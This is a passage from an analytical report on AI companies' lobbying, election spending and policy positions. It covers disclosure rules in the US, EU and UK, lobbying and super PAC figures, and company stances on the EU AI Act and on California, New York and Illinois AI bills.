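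Britain's statutory register covers much less. Under a 2014 law, businesses and people must register only if they are registered for value-added tax and communicate with a minister or a department's top civil servant on behalf of a paying client, according to the Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists' *Summary of investigation*. A developer's own employees have no outside client, so they can meet ministers and hand them research without registering. The government publishes records of ministers' meetings, but Transparency International UK found that some of the most common descriptions in 2025 were as vague as "to discuss the industrial strategy". In July 2026 the official Ethics and Integrity Commission recommended that everyone who lobbies the government should have to register, according to Unlock Democracy's *Campaigners welcome blueprint to overhaul Britain's broken lobbying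 rules* (2026). In October the commission was still urging the government to move faster in its *Annual Letter to the Prime Minister on the health of ethical standards*.

California has one of the few rules that put a funder's name where the public will see it. Under the state's campaign finance law, an organization counts as a sponsor of an election committee if, for example, it and its members and employees provide at least 80 percent of the committee's money. The committee must then include the sponsor in its name. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form the state requires from limited liability companies, lists a committee named the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, "sponsored by OpenAI" and a second sponsor. The form also lists the parent of OpenAI's operating company and the parent's members, including Microsoft.

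Campaign advertisements in California must also list the committee's largest donors. But these rules apply to election committees, so a group that only publishes studies does not have to put its funder in its name. A committee can cite a study in its advertisements without reporting who paid for the study.

### Testimony and public comments

Witnesses from outside government who testify before the U.S. House of Representatives must disclose federal grants and contracts, and money from foreign governments, that relate to the subject of the hearing and date from the previous 36 months. Since 2021, witnesses have also had to report whether they are a director, officer or adviser of an organization with an interest in the subject. A professor would therefore have to disclose a seat on a developer's advisory board, but not that the developer's grants fund their laboratory. The Senate has no similar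 rule that covers all its committees.

Federal agencies generally ask even less of people who comment on proposed rules. The law on rulemaking doesn't require commenters to reveal who funded them or the studies they attach, and many agencies accept anonymous comments. One exception was the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's 2013 proposal to limit silica dust. The agency asked people who submitted studies to state who had funded the research and whether an interested party had reviewed the results before publication, but it didn't require them to answer.

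Charity tax law is stricter than the Lobbying Disclosure Act on testimony. Under tax law, a charity that testifies about a bill on its own initiative engages in direct lobbying unless an exception applies, while the act excludes all testimony to Congress from its definition of "lobbying contact".

### Journals, conferences and think tanks

Academic publishing comes closest to requiring documents to name their funders. A disclosable tie is funding, employment or collaboration recent enough that a journal requires an author to report it.

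The American Economic Association's journals require authors to name everyone who funded the research. Authors must also name any interested party that has paid them $10,000 or more in the past three years, and report whether anyone had the right to review the paper before it circulated. An interested party's stake can be financial, political or ideological, so the rule covers foundations that campaign for AI regulation as well as developers that oppose it. The association also urges economists to follow these principles in opinion pieces and testimony, but it can't enforce them there.

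Leading medical journals use a disclosure form that asks authors to report payments of any size. It covers all support for the work itself, with no time limit, and other relevant relationships from the past 36 months. The journals also ask authors to describe the funder's role in designing the study, analyzing the data and deciding whether to publish. Otherwise, an author could thank a company for its support without revealing that the company could have blocked the paper.

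NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, asks authors to declare funding for the work and competing interests from the previous 36 months. The statement appears in the final paper but not in the anonymous version that reviewers read.

AI researchers often post papers on the preprint server arXiv before or instead of peer review. arXiv does not require a funding statement, though its moderators screen for topic and basic quality. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped taking position papers that no peer-reviewed journal or conference had accepted. This rule may keep out some corporate advocacy, but it does not cover company data reports that present new results.

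The imaginary professor would have to name the developer if she published in an economics journal, but she would probably not have to name anyone if she posted the paper online and a lobbyist sent it to Congress that week. Under the three-year limits, she would also have no tie to disclose if the developer had stopped funding her laboratory four years ago and had nothing to do with this paper.

Journals also depend on authors to be honest and to understand the rules. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's research blog identifies more than a thousand people who received its grants or fellowships, but a large publication database contained only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. The comparison is rough, since one person can write many papers or none, and databases miss some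 acknowledgments. Stronger evidence comes from papers in which authors named an industry funder but declared no competing interests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not think these researchers were hiding anything. They suspect that many consider the money irrelevant to their work, and they note that journals have few ways to check.

Think tanks mostly set their own rules on naming funders. An American think tank that is a public charity reports its large donors to the IRS but can remove their names from the public copy. A 501(c)(4) group, a type of nonprofit that may lobby without limit and do some election work, no longer has to give the IRS its donors' names. Some think tanks publish donor lists anyway, and Brookings also named its technology donors on the paper by Vipra and Korinek. A list on a website is less useful than a disclosure on the paper, because someone who receives the paper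 as an email attachment would have to suspect a connection and look for it.

### Where the gaps are

The table compares the rules for each type of document. The last column lists what a reader may be unable to find out even if everyone follows them.

| Document | US Lobbying Disclosure Act | EU Transparency Register | Other rules | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company report, policy paper or executive's essay | Publication is not a contact; the cost counts if the company meant it for use in contacts | Covers it if the company aims to influence EU policy | No tax deduction if the work supports lobbying of legislators | The cost, and whether it was for lobbying |
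| Commissioned study | Same as above | Covers commissioned research with the same aim | Depends on where the study appears | The sponsor, if the study does not name it |
| Funded paper in a journal | The author is outside unless the company pays for contacts | Position of an independent author is unclear | Most leading journals require authors to declare funders | Older ties, and any that authors consider irrelevant |
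| The same paper as a preprint | Same as above | Same as above | arXiv requires no funding statement | The funder |
| Think tank report | Publication is not a contact | Names donors that give over 10 percent of the budget and over €10,000 | A fair report is not lobbying under charity tax law | Smaller donors in the EU; possibly all donors in the US |
| Testimony to Congress | Excludes it from contacts | Does not apply | The House asks about government money and formal roles | Company grants to the witness |
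| Comment to a US agency | Excludes it from contacts | Does not apply | Agencies seldom ask about funding | Who paid for the comment and the attached studies |
| Research handed to a British minister | Does not apply | Does not apply | Register covers only lobbyists with paying clients | That a company's own staff supplied it |
| California election committee's advertisement | Does not apply | Does not apply | Must name sponsors and largest donors | Who paid for the research it cites |

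## What lobbying and election filings show

Lobbying reports and election filings are the main public record of what AI companies spend on American politics. They are good evidence of how much effort a company is making and which subjects it cares about, but much weaker evidence of what it wanted or whether it succeeded.

### Federal lobbying totals

Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other company, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI each spent about $3 million.

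| Company | 2025 | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Amazon | $17.89 million | $4.4 million | $4.36 million |
| Google | $13.10 million (all of Alphabet, its parent) | $2.9 million | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $9.36 million | $2.6 million | $2.69 million |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $1.3 million | $1.25 million |
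| Anthropic | $3.13 million | $1.56 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

Anthropic's figures up to March 2026 are from its own reports, which the website LegiList compiles. OpenAI's 2025 figure is the sum of the quarterly amounts in Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025) and *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). Most of the other 2026 figures are from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Amazon's second-quarter figure is from Quartz (2026). Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) gives the first-quarter figures for Microsoft and Nvidia, and Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) gives the second-quarter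 figures for Nvidia and Anthropic.

Meta spent more than eight times as much on lobbying as Anthropic in 2025, but that ratio may not hold for AI lobbying alone, because the filings don't divide spending by subject. In early 2026 Meta's lobbyists also worked on privacy, encryption, copyright and children's online safety, while almost everything Anthropic lobbies on is related to AI.

Anthropic spent $210,000 on lobbying in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, and its own reports add up to $720,000 for 2024. In the first half of 2026 it spent $3.53 million, more than in all of 2025. OpenAI spent $5.01 million from 2023 to 2025, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group. Subtracting its 2025 spending leaves about $2 million for 2023 and 2024 combined. In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.22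 million. Nvidia's spending rose sevenfold between 2024 and 2025. Google and Microsoft were spending about as much in early 2026 as in previous years, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of reporting by the Financial Times.

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, again the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent a record amount that quarter, nearly $6 million in total, according to the Albanian news site 24 Orë (2026, *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington*). Their combined spending in the second quarter was $4.42 million.

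### Why published totals disagree

POGO gives a higher figure, $7.5 million, for the same three companies and quarter, and says this was 23 percent more than in the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the companies' own reports for that quarter add up to $4.42 million. POGO probably added the fees that outside lobbying firms reported receiving from the three companies. If so, it counted some of the money twice, because a company that files its own report is supposed to include what it pays outside firms. Both sets of figures show spending rising.

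Totals also depend on which parts of a company the analyst includes. *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $226,000 Per Day* (2026), by Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform, reports that Alphabet spent $5.3 million in the second quarter of 2026, while Axios reports that Google spent $3.57 million. Issue One's figure for Anthropic matches everyone else's, so the gap probably comes from other Alphabet businesses that file separately.

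News stories often give a running total for the year, so readers have to subtract to find the figure for one quarter. Anthropic's reports add up to $2.29 million for January to September 2025 and $1.28 million for January to June, so it spent $1.01 million in the third quarter.

This only works if the running total is right. Anthropic first reported $910,000 for the second quarter of 2025 and later amended it to $920,000, and both versions are still in the database. Adding up every report gives $3.20 million for the nine months and implies that Anthropic spent $1.92 million in the third quarter, nearly twice the true figure. The lobbying tracker Legis1 seems to have made this mistake. Its total of $3.92 million for Anthropic's in-house lobbying since March 2024 matches the company's reports through September 2025 only if both versions are included.

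The most widely quoted figure for AI lobbying in 2025, roughly $130 million, is not a good estimate of what companies spent on it. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, the figure is the income of outside lobbying firms from reports that mention AI or a related term. It excludes in-house lobbying, which makes up most of Anthropic's lobbying spending, for example. It also includes work that has little to do with AI, because a firm that lobbied for one client on AI and taxes doesn't have to split the fee, and because the search terms included "robotics" and "smart glasses". The figure is useful for comparing one year with another, and Bloomberg Government found that income in the last quarter of 2025 was 38 percent higher than a year earlier.

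Some spending never appears in the filings. Bloomberg Government reports that TurbineOne, an AI defense company, works with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate on its AI messaging. Forbes Tate is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so nobody has to disclose the fees.

### One quarterly report

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June covers seven issue areas, including defense, energy, health care and labor, and names seven lobbyists. It lists twelve numbered bills, among them the Chip Security Act, the GUARD Act and the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, along with the annual defense bill, the federal budget and a rule on chip exports. The lobbyists contacted both chambers of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Treasury departments.

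The first-quarter report that Anthropic (2026) filed in April covers only three issue areas and doesn't list Commerce or Treasury. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company's models went offline while it tried to negotiate, according to Axios. This is plausibly why Anthropic's lobbyists contacted Commerce, but the later report doesn't give the dates or subjects of individual contacts.

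Three of the seven lobbyists listed in the first-quarter report were new. One had been a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025, and another had been deputy chief of staff to a House member until January 2026.

It is much harder to tell what Anthropic asked for. In the first quarter, its lobbyists discussed the budgets of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which collect official data on the economy. Anthropic might have wanted better data on how AI affects jobs, but its lobbying report would look the same if it had wanted the budgets cut. In the second quarter, it lobbied on three bills about work and the economy. That quarter's report doesn't show whether Anthropic supported them, how much of the $1.97 million it spent on them, or whether its lobbyists handed over any research.

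The second-quarter report also never mentions preemption, although it was one of the most disputed issues in Congress. If Anthropic's lobbyists discussed it, they could have reported it under "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", a phrase that would fit almost any AI bill. So a company may have lobbied on an issue even if its report doesn't mention it.

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 is much vaguer. OpenAI spent $890,000 and listed four lobbyists, who contacted Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Labor departments. But the report describes what they discussed only by topic, such as "artificial intelligence", "copyright" and "cybersecurity", and names no bills. Anthropic may just have described its lobbying more fully, so its longer list is not evidence that it lobbied on more bills than OpenAI.

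### Counting lobbyists

*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the advocacy group Public Citizen, searched House lobbying records from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centers. It found that 3,570 lobbyists, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, reported working on at least one of these in 2025, up from 1,332, or 11 percent, in 2022. About 90 percent of the 2025 group specifically mentioned AI.

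This count includes any lobbyist who reported AI as a subject at least once in the year, so someone who spent an afternoon on an AI clause in a health bill counts as much as someone who worked only on AI all year. This distorts the ranking of clients. Intuit, which makes tax software, had 51 AI lobbyists in 2025, more than Amazon. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce came first with 91, but it lobbies on practically everything.

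Some of the growth could also come from AI's spread into other industries rather than extra lobbying, because people who were already lobbying on health care or defense would have started to mention it. "Every client has AI embedded now," the head of one lobbying firm told Bloomberg Government. But the number of organizations that reported lobbying on these issues rose from 304 to 1,024 in three years, and a change in wording alone is unlikely to explain that.

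Tanglis and O'Grady point out that their search also misses some lobbyists. One who wrote "energy infrastructure" might have been working on data centers. To capture how much work there is, they also count each lobbyist-client pairing, so a lobbyist with five clients counts five times. The number of pairings rose from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025, and 82 percent were with companies or their trade groups.

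Tanglis and O'Grady say that the surge in lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI", but a count of lobbyists can't show this. Congress might have failed to act anyway, and the lobbyists were not all asking for the same thing. For example, the Recording Industry Association of America, a corporate trade group, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025 while pressing the government to protect copyright from AI companies.

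### Who pays for the election groups

AI companies and a few of their executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and other political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), published five weeks before the vote. This total combines company and personal money, which are better counted separately.

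| Donor | Whose money | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Company | Public First Action | $40 million |
| Meta | Company | Two groups active in state elections | $65 million committed |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Personal | Leading the Future | $25 million given, $50 million committed |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Personal | MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump | $25 million |
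| Seven OpenAI employees | Personal | Guardrails Alliance, which backs tighter safety rules | More than $215,000 |

Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wants a single federal law, said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). Besides the Brockmans, its donors include Andreessen Horowitz, the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, and the AI company Perplexity. But the network's main super PAC had reported only $75.8 million in receipts by the end of June 2026 (Fearn, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, 2026). The larger figure covers the whole network and seems to include pledges not yet paid.

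OpenAI has said that Greg Brockman donated in a personal capacity and that it doesn't control the network. The filings are consistent with this, since they list the Brockmans as the donors, but they don't show how far Brockman's views differ from those of the company he helps run. Employees questioned OpenAI's policy chief about the connection at a meeting in May, and a few employees now fund the network's opponents. One research engineer gave at least $428,000 to two super PACs and three candidates who favor stronger safety rules. But the seven employees who gave to Guardrails Alliance contributed, in total, less than 1 percent of what the Brockmans gave Leading the Future.

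Public First Action, whose super PACs back supporters of binding rules, said it had raised $80 million by the end of June. It had spent about $20 million by then, and Leading the Future had spent more than $24 million on primaries. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million at first and another $20 million in late July. A spokesman told CNBC that the group could use the first gift only to educate the public about AI policy, not for political purposes. The restriction may matter less than it seems to, because a group with $20 million for education can save its other money for elections.

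Anthropic also set up a political action committee, AnthroPAC, but employees fund it and can give up to $5,000 each, according to Daily AI News' *AI Giant Anthropic Files to Launch 'AnthroPAC' Amid Clash With Trump Administration*.

### The Bores primary

The two networks fought most directly over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that puts safety and reporting requirements on the largest AI developers. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him, and groups that favor AI safeguards spent more than $19 million to support him. He narrowly lost to Micah Lasher.

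The side that spent more than twice as much therefore lost, which is a good reason not to treat spending as a measure of influence. The money may still have had an effect, since Bores might have lost by more without it, and attack ads may be more effective per dollar than supportive ones.

Leading the Future supported the version of the RAISE Act that New York finally passed. It opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stronger version, before Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties. Someone who saw only the filings would probably conclude, wrongly, that the group opposed the law.

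By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters. Public First Action's candidates had lost only one of 11 races, Bores's. These records are weak evidence of influence because the groups choose whom to support. A group that wants members of Congress to be grateful to it has good reason to back candidates who would win anyway.

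The cryptocurrency industry offers the best precedent for success. Its super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections, and Congress later passed a major bill on stablecoins, which are digital currencies tied to assets such as the dollar. Campaign Legal Center thinks the AI donors are closely following this model. The spending may have helped pass the bill, but the order of events doesn't show what Congress would have done without it.

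### Gifts to attorneys general's associations

AI companies also give money to groups that help elect state attorneys general, who enforce many of the new AI laws. Under California's and New York's new AI safety laws, for example, they can seek penalties of $1 million or more from a developer. In *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them*, Moore (2026) found from tax disclosures that companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon have given more than $2 million to the Democratic and Republican attorneys general associations since the start of 2025. This is small compared with the super PAC money, but there are far fewer attorneys general than members of Congress.

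In the second quarter of 2026, Google gave the Republican and Democratic associations $250,000 each, Meta gave them $200,000 each, and Amazon gave them $125,000 each. Companies that give the same amount to both parties probably care more about access to the winner than about who wins. Anthropic gave $250,000 to the Republican association in May, its first gift to either association. Elon Musk's company xAI gave $25,000 to the Democratic association while suing California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, over a law on training data. Bonta was also investigating xAI over sexual deepfakes made with its Grok model.

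OpenAI has given $200,000 to the Democratic association and $75,000 to the Republican one. The gifts didn't keep attorneys general from either party from taking legal action against it. In June 2026, Florida's Republican attorney general sued the company over child safety, and a coalition led by New York's Democratic attorney general subpoenaed it.

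## What companies asked lawmakers for and what they said in public

Lobbying filings rarely show what a company wanted, but its letters, submissions and testimony usually do. Readers can also use these documents to check the common charge that AI companies call for regulation in public and then fight it when a legislature tries to pass some.

This charge is easy to make unfairly, because a company can want regulation and still think a particular bill is bad. Its objection is more likely to be honest if it proposed a workable alternative and supported that alternative when lawmakers came to vote on it.

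### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke the licenses. Five weeks later, TIME published *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), which included a seven-page paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022. TIME had used freedom of information requests to get documents about OpenAI's contacts with the European Commission.

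The AI Act, which was then a draft, puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. EU lawmakers were considering whether general-purpose systems, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, should fall into that category. OpenAI asked for several changes:

- General-purpose systems should not count as high-risk by default.
- Lawmakers should drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for a human's work. OpenAI thought the Act's labeling rules were enough.
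- Some uses in hiring and education, such as drafting a job description or exam questions for a person to check, should not count as high-risk.
- Companies should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment first.

The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and it left out the amendment OpenAI disliked. It also added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions. Developers of "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large amounts of data, got a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosures about copyrighted training data. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported this separate category.

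OpenAI said that European policymakers had asked for its views and that it had commented on the draft as it then stood. The dates support this explanation slightly, since OpenAI sent the paper before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman testified, and it may have changed its mind in that time. But later in May 2023 Altman told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act and that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, a threat he soon withdrew.

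Licensing a few very powerful systems is also a different policy from treating every general-purpose system as high-risk, so Altman could sincerely have wanted the first and not the second. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have offered Europe anything like licensing. A Commission official told Perrigo that when OpenAI's staff first visited in June 2022, they "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". In the paper that followed, OpenAI described its safety measures at length and called its approach "industry-leading". Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now summed this up as "trust us to self-regulate". That is a bit harsh, since OpenAI accepted labeling rules and later the foundation-model category, though both were much milder than what Altman described to the senators.

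It's harder to say whether the paper changed the law. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another advocacy group. But Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to move the burden from the makers of general-purpose systems to the companies that use them for high-risk purposes, and lawmakers may have had their own doubts. The meeting records also contain little detail, though most private meetings leave even less of a record. According to the Commission's note on the June 2022 meeting, OpenAI wanted to "know how they could help" and was worried about the high-risk category. The official, who spoke anonymously, remembered OpenAI expressing a fear of overregulation.

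### The EU code and the push to simplify the Act

The final AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, kept separate duties for general-purpose models and added stricter ones for the most powerful. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers could follow to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, though Google warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

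Signing is better evidence that a company supports regulation than a speech is, because it commits the company to something specific. But it doesn't prove enthusiasm, since the duties in the Act were binding anyway and a developer that refused to sign would have to show its compliance another way.

Also in July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause important parts of the Act for two years. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, as part of a package to "simplify" digital rules. The lobbying could well have contributed, but the technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late. The proposed delay did not cover the main duties of companies that make general-purpose models, so American frontier developers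 were not the obvious beneficiaries.

### Four companies on SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the first American bill on frontier AI to reach a governor for signature. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to adopt a safety and security protocol and test whether a model could help someone cause mass casualties or carry out a very damaging cyberattack. Early versions would also have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee developers.

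OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on August 21. It agreed that frontier models should be made safe but argued that only the federal government should regulate them, because the risk of chemical, biological or nuclear attacks is a matter of national security and a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation. It accepted that states could deal with deepfakes, bias in hiring and data center construction.

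Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is nearly true. OpenAI did object to giving California's attorney general and a new state board a role, but only because they were part of a state government. It did not claim that the safety tests were unworkable.

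OpenAI's opposition to a state bill is consistent with Altman's Senate testimony, in which he asked for a federal agency. But the alternative OpenAI offered in its letter is weak. It wrote that members of Congress had presented bills "to regulate frontier AI models" and named three that it supported. It said one would back the federal AI Safety Institute, another would give more people access to AI research resources, and the third would strengthen the AI workforce. As described, none of them would require a developer to test a model or publish a safety plan. OpenAI also did not mention the licensing agency Altman had asked for.

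Meta's objections were more technical. In a June letter to Wiener, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta complained that the bill required safety tests for which no benchmarks existed. It also said developers would stop releasing open source models if they could be held responsible for what other people did with them. Wiener answered that the bill didn't cover startups or ban open source. Both could be right, because an exempt startup could still lose out if Meta stopped giving away the model the startup builds on.

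Google warned that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Its formal position was milder. A committee analysis quoted in Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* listed Google as opposed unless amended and Meta as having only "concerns". The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its co-signers agreed that AI safety rules were "critical" but told the governor that no amendment could have fixed this bill.

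The Markup also noticed that Meta, Microsoft and Google wrote long letters but said little in them about the bill's whistleblower protections. A company might keep quiet about a provision because it has no objection, or because objecting would look bad.

Anthropic made by far the most detailed set of requests, which included objections to the whistleblower provisions. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as written but would if the legislature made all the changes it requested. In an August 21 letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and the version it had requested.

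| What Anthropic asked for in July | What it reported in August |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Done, but another agency got some of its powers |
| Before any harm occurs, punish companies mainly for having no safety plan or lying about it | Substantially narrowed, but the attorney general could still seek court orders |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Not done |
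| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours | Still too short |
| Protect whistleblowers only on matters related to the safety plan | Still too broad |

Anthropic's main idea was to let companies write their own safety plans and make them share liability if a flawed plan contributed to a catastrophe. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. The first time it applied its own safety policy to a product, it found "many ambiguities", and it feared that a state agency would lock in bad rules. The obvious objection is that liability after a catastrophe comes too late for the victims and may not deter a company that could never pay for the damage.

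Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was "not certain of this", and it did not ask him to sign. It had proposed a real alternative, got perhaps half of it, and gave a partial endorsement. Anthropic had said in July that it might or might not support a bill with only some of the changes it wanted, though Wiener could still reasonably have hoped for more.

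Anthropic's letter is the best evidence in the SB 1047 fight that a company's letter changed the bill, because it made specific requests and many of them appeared in the text within weeks. The evidence is weaker for the Frontier Model Division, because other people had also disliked it and Wiener had already told an audience of startup founders in July that he was open to dropping it.

The Assembly passed the bill 41–9 on August 28, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, and Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He did not rely on OpenAI's argument, and he disagreed with people who thought California had no role in the national security risks of AI. He added that a California-only approach "may well be warranted"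 if Congress did not act.

A year later he signed a law that also singles out the largest developers. He may have changed his mind, or the veto message may have left out some of his reasons. None of these documents record what companies told him in private.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

That law was SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It creates no new liability rules. Companies have 15 days to report most incidents, the period Anthropic asked for in 2024. Shortly before the final vote, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits.

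Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, while the legislature could still reject it. It said it would prefer federal rules but that AI “won’t wait for consensus in Washington”. It had told Newsom much the same about Congress in 2024, so its position on state laws was consistent. But it had slightly lowered its standards for a good law. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic had warned that with transparency alone, companies could adopt very weak safety practices and risk only public disapproval. It therefore called for stronger incentives, such as liability, as one of three essential elements. SB 53 lets the attorney general fine companies that break their own frameworks, but it also lets the companies decide what those frameworks contain. Anthropic presumably thought this was much better than no law.

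In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU code or had a safety agreement with federal testers. This was a workable alternative, at least for companies that had already signed the code or an agreement. OpenAI did not endorse SB 53 before it passed.

New York's legislature passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million before signing the bill in December, and brought the rest of the text closer to California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result and also asked for a federal law.

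*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that New York also dropped an audit requirement after months of talks in which industry had heavy influence. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports instead that New York kept a single audit, required when a developer becomes large enough for the law to cover it. Either way, New York's law was weaker on audits than the one Illinois adopted a few months later. The public can see what was removed from New York's bill but not who asked for the removal, because the negotiations were private.

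### Rival bills in Illinois

In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing Illinois bills on disasters caused by AI. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February. The bill would exempt a frontier developer from liability if its model caused at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, as long as the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm "intentionally or recklessly". The exemption would also cover attacks with biological or nuclear weapons.

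Anthropic supported SB 3261, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). The bill would require developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection, set up a system for reporting incidents, and make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Anthropic called the OpenAI-backed bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Its view of liability had not changed since 2024, when it wanted the law to make developers share responsibility for catastrophes.

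OpenAI said SB 3444 would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. According to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026), the bill would also have lapsed if Congress passed its own rules. This provision fits OpenAI's preference for federal law.

Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities usually doesn't depend on a company's state of mind, so SB 3444 set "the bar very low". Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected to the bill's central trade, which would have given companies near-total protection in return for publishing a safety plan that nobody enforced. If no company can insure itself against a billion-dollar catastrophe that a stranger causes with its product, as a defender could argue, that is a reason to cap damages or create a government backstop.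 The bill did neither, so victims would have had to cover their own losses.

The legislature instead passed a third bill, SB 315, which both companies supported. It copies most of the California and New York laws and adds annual independent audits. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger. In 2024 Anthropic had complained that a 72-hour deadline was more likely to distract people from an incident than to help, but it supported SB 315 despite the same deadline. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits start a year later.

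OpenAI then distanced itself from SB 3444. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that giving the bill blanket support had been an oversight, according to ClawdBytes (2026), which summarized an interview in WIRED. That explanation seems incomplete. OpenAI had testified for the bill, as PPC Land reported, and a spokesperson had defended its approach to the press. The limit on liability was also the bill's main provision. Perhaps OpenAI liked the safety reports and paid too little attention to the rest, but it's at least as likely that the company withdrew its support because the reaction was so bad.

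OpenAI's public statements on Illinois's SB 315 were consistent with its position before the vote, when it supported a binding law that included audits California had rejected. After Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in July, OpenAI called the audits significant in an opinion piece for the Daily Herald, a newspaper in the Chicago suburbs.

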